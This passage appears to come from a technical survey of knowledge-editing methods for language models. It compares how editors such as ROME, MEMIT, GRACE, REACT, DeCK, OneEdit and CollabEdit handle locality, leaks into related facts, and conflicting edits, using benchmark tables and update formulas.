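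The finished system is still much better at leaving unrelated prompts unaffected than at applying edits to reworded requests. Across three models and three datasets, with 839 to 1,301 edits each, edit success was at least 95.5 percent and locality at least 98.1 percent, but generalization was only 22 to 47 percent. On a sample of 256 CounterFact edits, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rewordings. When Li and colleagues removed the calibration step, which sets the thresholds, locality fell by 96.5 points and generalization rose slightly. AlphaEdit had the opposite profile on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with generalization of 80 to 90 percent and locality of 33 to 58 percent.

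### Leaks into other facts about the subject

The questions most at risk from edit 1 are the other questions about Mira. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called FINE-KED to measure this. Each edit comes with facts that have the same subject but an unrelated relation, such as a country's capital when the edit changes its president. They ran several weight editors on this benchmark and on CounterFact's neighbour prompts. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3 8B:

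| Editor | Other facts about the subject | CounterFact neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 85.9% |
| ROME | 53.0% | 77.3% |
| MEMIT | 61.5% | 80.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6% | 78.5% |
| DiKE | 70.6% | 82.8% |

The two columns come from different datasets and measures, so each score is best compared with the unedited model's score in the same column. ROME lowered the score by 28 points on other facts about the subject and by 9 on neighbours, while AlphaEdit lowered them by 15 and 7. Testing only on CounterFact, which covers neighbours, would have underestimated the damage by half or more.

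DiKE, the team's own editor, reduces the leak by changing the write and keeping MEMIT's address. It first trains a small network to split the subject's representation into a part that carries the edited relation and a part that carries everything else. Let W₃ be the matrix that reads the second part. DiKE penalises any change that W₃ would pick up, and the best update turns out to be

Δ = (I + W₃ᵀW₃)⁻¹ Δ_MEMIT

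If W₃ reads some direction of the output with strength σ, the formula divides MEMIT's change in that direction by 1 + σ². The questions about Mira's employer and birthplace still share a key and receive the same added vector, but less of that vector now affects the answer about her birthplace. This recovers about half of MEMIT's loss. The rest presumably remains because the learned split is imperfect.

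Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, asked what these wrong answers are. Their benchmark, EVOKE, measures how much probability the edited model gives to the edit's new object when that object is the wrong answer. One test keeps the subject and changes the relation, and another keeps the relation and changes the subject. A third, called prefix distraction, states the edit and then asks about someone else, as in "Mira works for Lab N. Which lab does Jonas work for?" These are the average probabilities of the new object in GPT-J:

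| Editor | Same subject | Same relation | After a statement of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.5% | 56.5% | 77.4% |
| ROME | 54.2% | 2.5% | 26.1% |
| MEMIT | 33.5% | 1.0% | 18.3% |
| ROME with LTI | 10.2% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

ROME and MEMIT compute an edit's key from the subject's name, and the new object appears wherever that name does. Fine-tuning ties the new object to the whole prompt, so the object also leaks into prompts about other subjects with the same relation.

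In the unedited model's row, GPT-J ranked the right answer above the new object on 84 percent of the same-relation questions, but on only 65 percent of the questions that followed a statement of the edit. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but stating an edit in the prompt, as in-context editing does, seems able to pull unrelated answers towards the new object.

Some obvious remedies made little difference or backfired. Training on rewordings of the edit improved generalization but worsened every leak, as one would expect if it makes the edit respond to a wider range of prompts. Adding examples about the subject's other relations helped. So did LTI, the team's own method, which gives the unedited model the new fact in its prompt and trains the edit to reproduce the resulting internal states and outputs. For ROME, LTI cut the same-subject figure from 54 to 10 percent and lowered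 the score on rewordings by 3 points. The right answer still scored higher than the new object on only 28 percent of same-subject questions, compared with 80 percent before editing.

### A gate against leaks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, put a gate in front of the edit. REACT leaves the weights alone and computes a vector r from pairs of sentences that differ in the old and new object. When a question arrives, a classifier compares the model's activations for the plain question with its activations when the prompt also states the edit. If the similarity exceeds 0.5, REACT changes the hidden state h to

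h + α · sign(h · r) · r

where α sets the size of the change. Otherwise h stays the same.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, REACT had an edit success of 95.6 percent on CounterFact, with 82.2 percent generalization and 100 percent locality, so it seems to avoid the trade-off. On EVOKE's same-subject questions, the average probability of the new object rounded to zero, and the right answer was more probable than the new object on 98 percent of questions, compared with 21 percent for MEMIT.

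But the probability of the right answer on same-subject questions averaged 30 percent with REACT and 56 percent with GRACE. GRACE's generalization was 1 percent in the same study, so it must have left most of these answers as the base model gave them. If REACT's gate had stayed closed, its figure should have been about as high. Zhong and colleagues present the lower probabilities as deliberate caution. A simpler explanation is that the gate often opens on questions about the same subject, and the added vector suppresses both the new object and the right answer. That would still be a leak under the scope equation, even though the new object never appears and CounterFact locality is perfect.

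### Looking beyond the neighbour prompts

A benchmark can only detect leaks in the questions it includes. To look for leaks beyond those questions, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, made three noisy versions of each of 2,000 CounterFact prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words. They then compared the final hidden states of the original and edited models on every version, using a score on which identical states get 100.

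After AlphaEdit made 1,000 edits to GPT2-XL, edit success was 99.6 percent, but CounterFact locality had fallen from 78.7 to 70.1 percent. The noisy prompts scored 67.7, and ordinary text prompts related to the edited facts scored 75.6. In LLaMA3, the noisy prompts scored higher (83.3), but the text prompts scored slightly lower (74.0).

It is hard to tell from these scores how much damage an edit does. A noisy version of "Mira works for" may still refer to Mira and her employer, in which case the hidden state should change. A score of 68 also doesn't show how many answers changed. The test does show that edits disturb a wider region than the neighbour prompts sample. Strengthening a penalty on this disturbance tenfold in LLaMA3 raised CounterFact locality from 78.3 to 80.5 percent, but lowered generalization from 90.4 to 89.4 and edit success from 99.3 to 98.1. The study tested only weight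 editors, so it does not show how far an overlay's region extends.

### When the base shows through

In-context editing has the opposite weakness, because the model can still give its original answer when the record is in the prompt. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls facts that resist this kind of edit "stubborn knowledge". In one example, the record states that the official language of France is English. Adding it to the prompt changed the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. The logit of "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and that of "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6. This closed most of the gap, but "French" was still ahead by 0.516, so a model that always outputs its top choice would still answer "French".

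Bi and colleagues tested IKE, the in-context editor, on multi-step questions from MQuAKE and gave it the relevant edits directly. It averaged 86 percent accuracy with Llama-2-7B-chat, 61 percent with the 13B version and 32 percent on the main dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They suggest that facts are harder to override in larger or better-trained models. That is plausible, though models can also get multi-step questions wrong because of bad reasoning. On the questions that IKE failed more than two thirds of the time, it scored 38 percent with the 7B model and 29 percent with the 13B.

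Their remedy, DeCK, runs the model with and without the record and scores each plausible token by

log P(token with record) − γ log P(token without record)

DeCK also boosts words that appear in the edit, which the following calculation ignores. In the French example, "French" led "English" by 7.055 without the record. With γ = 0.2, the subtraction lowers "French" by 1.411 more than "English", so "English" goes from trailing by 0.516 to leading by 0.895. On the hardest questions, DeCK raised IKE's scores to 56 and 49 percent. However, the results are sensitive to γ. On the full dataset with the 13B model, γ = 0.2 gave 84.6 percent and γ = 0.5 gave 48.5 percent, below IKE alone. Every question in the test depended on an edit, so the test couldn't measure how often the subtraction would spoil a right answer when the router fetches an irrelevant record.

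Retrieving the right edit was a bigger obstacle than overriding the base model's knowledge. When IKE had to retrieve its edits from the full store, its accuracy with the 7B model fell from 85.4 to 20.7 percent, and DeCK raised it only to 22.4 percent.

Base knowledge can also still affect a model's answers after an edit to its weights. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, wrote 1,000 corrections from ZsRE into LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They asked each question directly, then as a multiple-choice question that listed both the old and the new answer. They call it "surface compliance" when the model writes the new answer to the direct question but doesn't choose it from the list.

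| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit, two recent weight editors designed for long sequences of edits, barely changed the model's choices. Text supporting the old answer lowered RLEdit's figure further, to 15.9 percent. AlphaEdit shows no such gap on average, so editing weights doesn't inevitably cause surface compliance, but AlphaEdit also disturbed unrelated answers more than the other two editors did.

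Gu and colleagues conclude that the editors imitate the new answer without replacing the stored one. The address problem is a less dramatic possible explanation. A multiple-choice question is very different from the prompt used in the edit, so an edit with a narrow address may not reach it. Either way, the user sees the old fact again. Gu and colleagues left out overlays because they aren't meant to change the base's memory, but a router trained on plain questions could miss a multiple-choice version just as easily.

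### Why a quiet router scores well

In the threshold example, locality on unrelated questions was 100 percent at every setting. It would also be 100 percent at t = 0, where the overlay never fires and every edit fails. Suppose a benchmark draws 90 percent of its locality questions from unrelated topics and 10 percent from Mira's neighbourhood. At t = 1.5 the overlay changes 75 percent of the nearby answers, but its locality score is still 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 25 = 92.5 percent.

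The QAEdit benchmark, introduced in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), comes close to the extreme case. Its locality questions come from ZsRE. In the published example, the edit is about the photographer Grete Stern's husband, and the locality question is about when a clock tower in London was built. After 1,000 edits, GRACE had a locality of 100 percent on all three models tested, but under realistic conditions it gave the new answer to about 2 percent of the edited questions.

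Locality scoring also has problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its answers agreed with the dataset's on about a third of them, so the rest tested whether an edit preserved an answer the model had never given. Many studies also score locality by teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the reference answer one token at a time and counting how many tokens it predicts correctly. By this measure the unedited model scored 40.6 percent on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6 percent where it didn't. Teacher forcing can inflate the score on questions the model would answer differently, because a model that has been given "Massachusetts" can guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

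Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. As a baseline for question q, they use

D(q) = Σ f(y | q) log( f(y | q) / f*(y | q) )

where f and f* give the probabilities of each next token y before and after the edit. D is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. This would catch REACT's lowered probabilities, which a test of the top answer can miss. It wouldn't stop a quiet router from looking good, because D is exactly zero whenever an overlay stays off. For that, the benchmark has to ask nearby questions and report generalization beside locality.

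### Natural questions and free-form answers

QAEdit tests whether edits work in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly. Earlier papers had reported edit success of about 96 percent, but with one edit at a time and realistic testing, six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat.

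To find the cause, they changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8B. The usual test repeats the edited prompt exactly, applies teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the reference answer and gives credit for partial matches. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test conditions | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
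| Add a task instruction to the prompt | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Let the model generate its own tokens | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

GRACE fails mostly because it doesn't retrieve the stored edit. The instruction changes the activation that GRACE compares with its keys, apparently by enough to put it outside the radius. Even the 41.2 percent score may owe little to the edits, since Liu and colleagues found that a similar model scored 37.6 percent under teacher forcing on answers it didn't know. When GRACE doesn't apply an edit, the user gets the base model's answer, which was wrong for all of these questions. A larger radius might have helped, but with the drawback described in the threshold example.

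The last step hurt WISE most. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating it or adding something false. In one case, a model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then wrote the name over and over. The usual test cuts off this extra text. None of the four standard measures covers this kind of damage, in which an edit applies to the right question but still spoils the response. ALOE's training deals with a related problem by adjusting its addresses to the activations that occur while the model generates text. Without this adjustment, its edit success fell by 55 points.

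Neither overlays nor weight edits come out ahead overall in realistic tests. With single edits, ROME did far better than GRACE and WISE. After 1,000 edits in sequence, ROME answered almost no questions correctly, whether edited or unrelated, while GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but lost nearly all its edits. Yang and colleagues didn't test in-context editors, which keep readable records, so there is no comparable figure for them.

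### What an unchanged base guarantees

An overlay guarantees that the base model's answer stays the same whenever no edit fires, even on questions that no benchmark contains. This is a good reason to prefer an overlay for a medical or legal system with a large body of tested answers.

But the guarantee depends on the router, and it weakens as edits about one subject accumulate. In the test of ALOE's learned addresses, about 4.2 percent of wrong matches passed the threshold. Suppose an overlay holds ten edits about Mira, and each independently has this chance of being wrongly applied to a question about her birthplace. The chance that at least one is applied is 1 − 0.958¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Real errors won't be independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a router with a low error rate per edit can still be unreliable for a person with many edits.

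If the router misses a question inside the edit's scope, the unchanged base gives its outdated answer. For "Who pays Mira's salary?", that answer is Lab M.

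## Which edit wins when two give different answers to the same question

After edits 1 and 2, even a perfect router finds two stored edits that fit the question "Which lab does Mira work for?" equally well, one giving Lab N and the other Lab P. The system first has to detect that they disagree, which takes more information than the edits contain. It then needs a rule for choosing between them.

### When two edits conflict

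Mira's two employer edits conflict because her employer slot can hold only one value. The slot (aspirin, treats) can hold headache, fever and many other conditions, so adding fever shouldn't remove headache. Both pairs of edits have the same form when written as triples, so the system needs information on how many values each relation allows.

Some published definitions of conflict overlook relations that can have several correct answers. *CollabEdit* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for several organisations to edit one model together, treats any two edits with the same subject and relation but different objects as a conflict. Under this definition, an edit that gives fever as a symptom of a disease conflicts with one that gives headache, even though both can be correct.

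Editing a slot that has several true objects as if it had only one often makes the other true objects less probable. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested slots such as the five institutions where James J. Lovelace studied. They replaced one true object with a false one and then edited the true one back in, which should have left the other true objects as probable as before. With ROME in GPT-J, 67 percent of them became less probable when the objects were close in meaning, and 79 percent when they weren't. With MEMIT, the figures were 57 and 72 percent. Having MEMIT write several true objects together cut these to 2 and 4 percent, but edit success fell from above 99 percent to 94 and 80 percent.

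*FadeMem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), checks for disagreement before applying any rule. A language model compares each new record with similar old ones and classifies them as compatible, contradictory, or a general and a specific version of the same thing. Records of a headache and a fever would be compatible, so both would stay.

Edits to different slots can also interfere in the weights, as *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) describes for edits about the same subject. A rule for picking a winner can't help there, because both edits should be kept.

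### Matching names and relations

Edit 1 might be "Mira works for Lab N" and edit 2 might be "Lab P has hired Mira". To detect the conflict, the system has to turn both into values for (Mira, employer). If it stores the second as (Lab P, new hire, Mira), it misses the conflict and both edits stay active.

Matching edits too loosely is just as harmful. Suppose the system files Mira's employer and birthplace under one heading, "facts about Mira", and keeps only the newest entry under each heading. A correction to her birthplace then deletes the record of her employer.

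This happened in an experiment with MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025). One part of it gives a model a numbered list of facts, in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and asks about the final state. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a filter that groups the facts by relation and keeps the highest-numbered one in each group. With GPT-4o-mini doing the grouping, the filter found both groups needed for only 34 of 100 multi-step questions. In most of the other cases, it merged different relations into one group and deleted facts that no other entry contradicted. Splitting each question into steps and extracting the facts for one step at a time reversed the harm, though the team had refined its extraction prompt on the same questions.

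Regular wording makes matching much easier. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses 35 sentence patterns to map the benchmark's statements to 34 relations. The patterns were developed on one list of facts and parsed 98.6 percent of the 25,222 statements in the other three lists. All four lists use the same sentence templates, so edits that people type freely would be harder to parse.

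### Latest, most trusted, or ask

Most systems that state a rule let the latest edit win. *WilKE* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule as "the later the edit, the higher the priority". Deng and colleagues apply the same rule within each case, and Zheng and colleagues expect later edits to overwrite earlier ones when the two come from different rounds of editing.

This rule gives Lab P as long as the edits arrive in the order the events happened. If edit 2 arrives in March and a clerk enters edit 1 from a backlog in April, the rule gives the lab Mira has already left.

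*WilKE* uses the principle to judge edited models, but its editor doesn't enforce it. WilKE chooses which layer to change for each edit but doesn't check for earlier edits to the same slot. Its main test also avoids the problem, because Hu and colleagues edit the old answer back in after every edit.

*FadeMem* applies a softer version. When a new record contradicts an old one, it multiplies the old record's strength by

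exp(−ρ · a)

where ρ sets how strong the suppression is and a is the difference in age divided by a fixed window, capped at 1. With ρ = 1 and a 30-day window, an edit 2 that arrives a day after edit 1 leaves edit 1 with 97 percent of its strength. Even a gap of a month or more leaves it with 37 percent. Both employers stay in memory, and a quick correction hardly weakens the mistake it corrects.

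A system could instead trust the edit with the best source. If edit 1 came from a personnel database with a confidence of 0.95 and edit 2 from a news report with 0.90, the system would use edit 1 and still place Mira at Lab N after she had left. Both sources may have been right when they were written, but a confidence score doesn't show whether a fact is still true.

K-Edit's ranking of sources can cause such errors. It adds edits based on facts from a knowledge graph, which Markowitz and colleagues treat as the source of truth for those edits. When an edit makes Bill Gates the owner of the LA Lakers, K-Edit also adds an edit saying that the team's owner was born in Seattle. If another edit had changed Gates's birthplace, the model would receive two different answers about where he was born. Markowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the added edits may conflict with edits in their test data.

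*LARQL* lets users attach a confidence value to an inserted fact, but its README gives no rule for two stacked patches that set the same slot. If each of Mira's employer edits got its own key-value pair, the patch files wouldn't overlap, but both patches could still affect the answer. Removing the old patch before applying the new one avoids this.

Another option is to refuse the second edit and ask a person. This protects against mistakes and malicious edits, but Mira stays listed at Lab N until someone responds. People change jobs all the time, so most of these questions would be unnecessary. Asking the model to reconsider is no substitute for asking a person. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that rely too much on stored memories, adding "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in all four memory set-ups, by 9.9 to 27.7 percent. Accuracy also fell on questions that required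 choosing between old and updated memories.

### Keeping both answers

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the facts have dates. *History Matters* (2023) writes a fact as (s, r, o, start, end) and requires an edited model to answer questions about both the current value and earlier ones. The lookup rule then needs a time t:

answer(s, r, t) = the object whose period includes t

If Mira joined Lab N in 2024 and Lab P in 2026, a question about 2025 returns Lab N. A question with no date uses today's date and returns Lab P. Edit 2, which adds Lab P, also has to give the Lab N entry an end date, or both entries will apply today.

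Ordinary weight edits don't preserve history in this way. *PRISM Edit* (2026) gives the example of the US presidency passing from Biden to Trump in January 2025. After a standard edit, the model may name Trump even when asked about 2023. PRISM Edit builds on how the unedited model already handles dates in a question, and adds the new answer without discarding the old one. Its benchmark, TimeConflict, contains 22,708 records covering 24 relations.

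Dates can also preserve a mistake. If Mira never worked at Lab N and edit 1 was a typing error, a dated store would give her a false job history. The notation (s, r, o → o*) doesn't show whether the world changed or someone corrected a mistake, so the editor has to record which one happened. Databases with the same problem keep two dates for each fact, one for when it was true and one for when somebody entered it.

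CAPE-KG keeps both values and separates them by case instead of date. In one of its test cases, K-pop's country of origin is Turkey, and in another it is Germany. With the edits for all cases loaded and GPT-3.5 as the model, removing the update component that isolates them lowered accuracy from 79.0 to 74.3 percent. Separating edits by case suits hypothetical scenarios, or users who want separate sets of facts. It doesn't help two people who both want to know where Mira works now, because they could get different answers.

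### What the losing edit leaves behind

Even when the rule is clear, the old edit may not go away. Li and colleagues built the ConflictEdit dataset to test this with weight editors. It contains three kinds of edit pairs, in which one edit is made after the other.

- **Same-slot edits** change one slot twice, as with Mira's employer.
- **Reverse edits** reach one fact from both ends. For example, edit 1 changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and edit 2 changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice.
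- **Composite edits** are linked by a third fact, here that Shakespeare's notable work is Hamlet. Edit 1 changes the language of Hamlet from English to French, and edit 2 changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Li and colleagues then expect the model to give German as the language of Hamlet.

They used two main measures. The *conflict score* is the share of cases in which the new fact is more probable than the old one. For reverse and composite pairs, they calculated it once with the wording of edit 2 and once with a question closer to edit 1. The *conflict magnitude* measures how much of the old fact's probability edit 2 removes:

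CM = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

Here p₁ is the old fact's probability after edit 1 and p₂ its probability after edit 2. The value is 1 if the old fact has vanished, 0 if nothing has changed and negative if the old fact has become more probable. For composite edits, they used the same formula to measure damage to the linking fact. These are the results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Measure | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
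|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same slot: new fact wins | 100.0 | 95.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Same slot: old probability removed | 99.9 | 82.4 | 94.3 | 88.9 |
| Reverse: new fact wins, edit 2's wording | 99.6 | 88.9 | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| Reverse: new fact wins, other direction | 4.2 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse: old probability removed | 97.2 | 60.7 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Composite: new fact wins, edit 2's wording | 96.7 | 83.0 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
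| Composite: new fact wins, edit 1's question | 88.9 | 73.5 | 29.2 | 49.3 |
| Composite: old probability removed | 89.0 | 64.0 | 39.3 | 28.8 |
| Composite: linking fact's probability lost | 90.0 | 43.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 |

When both edits use the same slot, the later one nearly always wins, but the old answer can remain in the model. With MEMIT in the smaller GPT2-XL, the new answer won 84 percent of the time, while the old one lost only 32 percent of the probability that the first edit had given it. A later edit or an unusual wording could bring the old answer back.

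ROME and MEMIT fail on reverse edits because they take their keys from the subject. Edit 1 attaches Jacques to Marie's name and edit 2 attaches Maurice to Jacques's name, so edit 2 does not change the place where edit 1 is stored. Both edits survive at nearly full strength, so the score that compares them, about 56 percent, is close to chance. An overlay addressed by subject would have the same problem, though Li and colleagues tested only editors that change the weights.

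Fine-tuning seems to handle composite edits well, but it also cut the linking fact's probability by 90 percent. The model may answer "German" because that word now appears in many of its answers, as fine-tuned objects did in the EVOKE tests, and not because it still connects Hamlet with Shakespeare. The expected answer is also debatable, since an author can write in two languages. Another of the dataset's rules is that a mother's spouse is the child's father, which is false for stepfathers.

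### OneEdit: undo the old edit first

If old edits leave traces, a system can try to remove them before it writes a new edit. *CoME* (2025) uses unlearning to avoid conflicts. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a knowledge graph beside the model and uses it to decide which earlier edit to undo.

Suppose edit 1 is already in the model and a user types "Mira now works for Lab P". A small language model, fine-tuned to tell edits from ordinary questions, turns the sentence into the triple (Mira, employer, Lab P). OneEdit then looks up (Mira, employer) in the graph.

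- If the slot is empty, OneEdit adds the triple to the graph and edits the model.
- If the slot already holds Lab P, it does nothing.
- If the slot holds a different object, it undoes the edit that wrote the object, replaces the triple in the graph and makes the new edit.

To make the undo step possible, OneEdit saves the difference between the edited layers' weights before and after each edit. Call the difference for edit 1 θ₁ and the original weights W. The weights after edit 1 are W + θ₁. When edit 2 arrives, OneEdit computes

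W + θ₁ − θ₁ = W

and then makes edit 2 on the restored weights. If Mira later goes back to Lab N, OneEdit can subtract edit 2's difference and add θ₁ again without recomputing it. With GRACE as the editor, the cache holds hidden states instead of weight differences.

For relations that can be reversed, OneEdit also writes the *inverse triple*. Storing Ivana Trump as Donald Trump's wife also stores Donald Trump as Ivana's husband. When a later edit names Riccardo Mazzucchelli as her husband, OneEdit finds the existing value in the same slot and runs the undo step. This allows it to detect the reverse edits that ROME and MEMIT miss.

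OneEdit's published algorithm doesn't check whether a slot can hold several values. The inverse of edit 1 is (Lab N, employee, Mira). If a later edit adds Jonas as an employee, the algorithm finds Mira already in the slot (Lab N, employee) and removes her. OneEdit needs a list of single-valued relations to prevent this.

The graph also supplies related facts. In the main tests, OneEdit adds eight triples from around the edited subject and uses logical rules to derive more. For edit 1, it could derive that Mira works in Lyon and write that into the model as another edit.

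### Results with one, two and three users

Zhang and colleagues built two datasets of invented changes, about American politicians and academic figures. They simulated several users by having each one give the same slot a different value in turn. These are the percentages for GPT-J with one, two and three users:

| Editor | Edit success | Locality | Questions one step from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
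| ROME | 99.6 / 98.7 / 98.8 | 98.2 / 4.0 / 0.6 | 17.6 / 6.7 / 0.3 |
| MEMIT | 100 / 99.8 / 98.7 | 99.7 / 42.1 / 32.8 | 40.2 / 39.9 / 38.0 |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 99.5 / 83.3 / 83.2 | 94.7 / 98.9 / 98.3 | 71.3 / 70.6 / 69.9 |
| GRACE | 100 / 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| OneEdit with GRACE | 95.1 / 95.2 / 95.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 92.8 / 73.0 / 85.0 |

The one-user figures are for the politicians. The paper doesn't name the dataset for the other two.

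With ROME and MEMIT, the latest edit won even without the undo step. OneEdit lowered MEMIT's edit success by about 16 points when two or three users edited a slot. Its main benefit was protecting unrelated knowledge: it kept locality near 98 percent, while MEMIT's fell to 42 percent with two users and 33 percent with three. That benefit depends on the model. In Qwen2-7B, MEMIT's locality stayed at 99.8 percent with two and three users, so OneEdit had no damage to prevent, and it still lowered edit success by 12 to 15 points.

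GRACE's near-perfect success with several users is surprising because its published split rule disables both edits when their prompts are identical. Either the users' prompts differed or the software doesn't follow the published rule in this case.

The last column shows how much OneEdit gains from writing derived facts directly. GRACE alone answered none of these questions, so the combined system's 92.8 percent must come from the added triples. This is useful to someone who asks where Mira works, but the score overstates portability because the model can retrieve "Lyon" as an edit without connecting Mira's lab to its city. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores fall when the graph lacks the needed fact.

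The OneEdit paper also reports large time savings. On GPT-J, OneEdit using MEMIT took 10 seconds, while MEMIT alone took 18 with two users and 26 with three. But the OneEdit figure covers a single edit. The comparison is fair if an earlier value returns and the system can reuse its cached difference. If each user supplies a new value, OneEdit has to compute an edit for each one too.

### Is the subtraction exact?

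The undo step restores the old weights, apart from rounding, if nothing has changed them since the edit, but usually something has. For example, an engineer might write edit 1, then correct Mira's birthplace before replacing her employer.

Take keys of length one and an editor that closes each gap completely with a simple rank-one update. Edit 1, with key k₁ and gap r₁, adds r₁k₁ᵀ to the matrix W. The birthplace edit has key k₂ and target value v₂. Let s = k₁ · k₂ be the overlap. Edit 1 already contributes s r₁ at k₂, so the birthplace edit adds only what is still missing:

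r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂ − s r₁

Now subtract edit 1. At k₂, the layer returns

Wk₂ + r₂ = v₂ − s r₁

After edit 1 is subtracted, the birthplace edit misses its target by s r₁. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with Wk₂ equal to 0, edit 1's gap equal to 10 and the birthplace target equal to 4. The layer then returns 4 if the keys don't overlap (s = 0), −1 if s is 0.5, and −6 if s is 1. Since two edits about Mira have nearly the same key, undoing the edit about her old employer could ruin the correction to her birthplace.

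MEMIT's updates depend on the current weights in the same way, because it computes both the target and the gap from the already edited model. A system therefore can't add and remove OneEdit's cached differences without regard to order. In their tests with several users, Zhang and colleagues don't report whether earlier edits to other slots survive an undo.

Editing the old answer back in is even less exact. Hu and colleagues made 1,024 edits, following each with a second edit that restored the original answer. After all the edits and reversals with WilKE, GPT2-XL gave the original answer to only 16 percent of the edited prompts and GPT-J to 19 percent. With ROME, the figures were 12 and 11 percent. They call the remaining difference in the weights "toxicity". It builds up gradually and occasionally jumps, when a prompt barely activates the layer the editor has chosen and the editor compensates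 with a huge update.

Derived facts are harder to remove. The published steps undo the triple in the conflicting slot but don't include a step for the other triples that the same edit produced. After edit 2, the inverse triple (Lab P, employee, Mira) goes into a different slot from (Lab N, employee, Mira), so the old triple can remain. A question about Lab N's staff would then still return Mira.

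The derived city has a better chance of being undone, since edit 2 may produce "Mira works in Quito", which conflicts with "Mira works in Lyon" and triggers another undo. This works only if OneEdit includes the new city among the facts it adds. If an engineer withdraws edit 1 without replacing it, nothing conflicts with "Mira works in Lyon", so it stays. Linking every derived triple to the edit it came from would identify which triples to undo, but the subtraction would still be inexact.

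### Conflicts between organisations

A graph like OneEdit's has to contain every edit in readable form, but organisations that share a model may not want to reveal their edits. In CollabEdit, each organisation edits its own copy of the model and sends a server the weight update and a matrix computed from its keys. The server merges the updates without receiving the text of the edits, so it can't check whether two edits are for the same slot.

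Simply adding the updates would be wrong even without a conflict. Let organisation i have keys Kᵢ and gaps Rᵢ, and let C be K₀K₀ᵀ from MEMIT's protected sample. Its update Δᵢ satisfies

Δᵢ(C + KᵢKᵢᵀ) = RᵢKᵢᵀ

If one editor had made all the edits together, the update Δ would satisfy

Δ(C + Σⱼ KⱼKⱼᵀ) = Σᵢ RᵢKᵢᵀ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives CollabEdit's merging rule:

Δ = Σᵢ Δᵢ(C + KᵢKᵢᵀ)(C + Σⱼ KⱼKⱼᵀ)⁻¹

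In CollabEdit, the server can calculate the combined update from the individual updates and the matrices KᵢKᵢᵀ. With ten copies of GPT-J and 500 edits in each, CollabEdit's edit success was 99.1 percent, almost the same as for a single batch of 5,000 edits. An ordinary method that adds scaled updates reached 73.3 percent.

The server could remove one organisation's edits exactly from a round by leaving that organisation out of both sums in the formula and recomputing Δ. It can't just subtract the organisation's contribution, because that contribution depends on everyone else's keys. The organisations would also have to redo any later rounds, because those started from the old result.

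Merging everything exactly doesn't settle who is right. If one organisation sends Lab N for Mira and another sends Lab P in the same round, both edits have the same key k. Write q for kᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how easily the layer can change at that key. The merged update moves the layer's output by

(r_N + r_P) · q / (1 + 2q)

where r_N and r_P are the gaps for the two labs. As q grows, this approaches the midpoint between the two targets. The model has no reason to prefer either lab at that point, and it might even name a third.

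Zheng and colleagues propose that organisations report edits that aren't working. The server then keeps one of the conflicting edits by a rule agreed in advance, such as first come, first served, and the organisation that made it strengthens it with related facts. Under first come, first served, Mira would stay at Lab N if edit 1 reached the server first, which is the opposite of WilKE's principle. Zheng and colleagues note that their test has no objective standard for which edit to keep.

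They tested the remedy on 1,000 conflicting pairs. The model gave the chosen answer in 37 percent of cases before the remedy and 77.6 percent after it. On average, the chosen answer went from being 18.1 points less probable than the other answer to 17.6 points more probable. That is a large improvement, but more than a fifth of the edits the server chose still failed. The test combined choosing a winner with adding related facts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

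### Choosing among stored records

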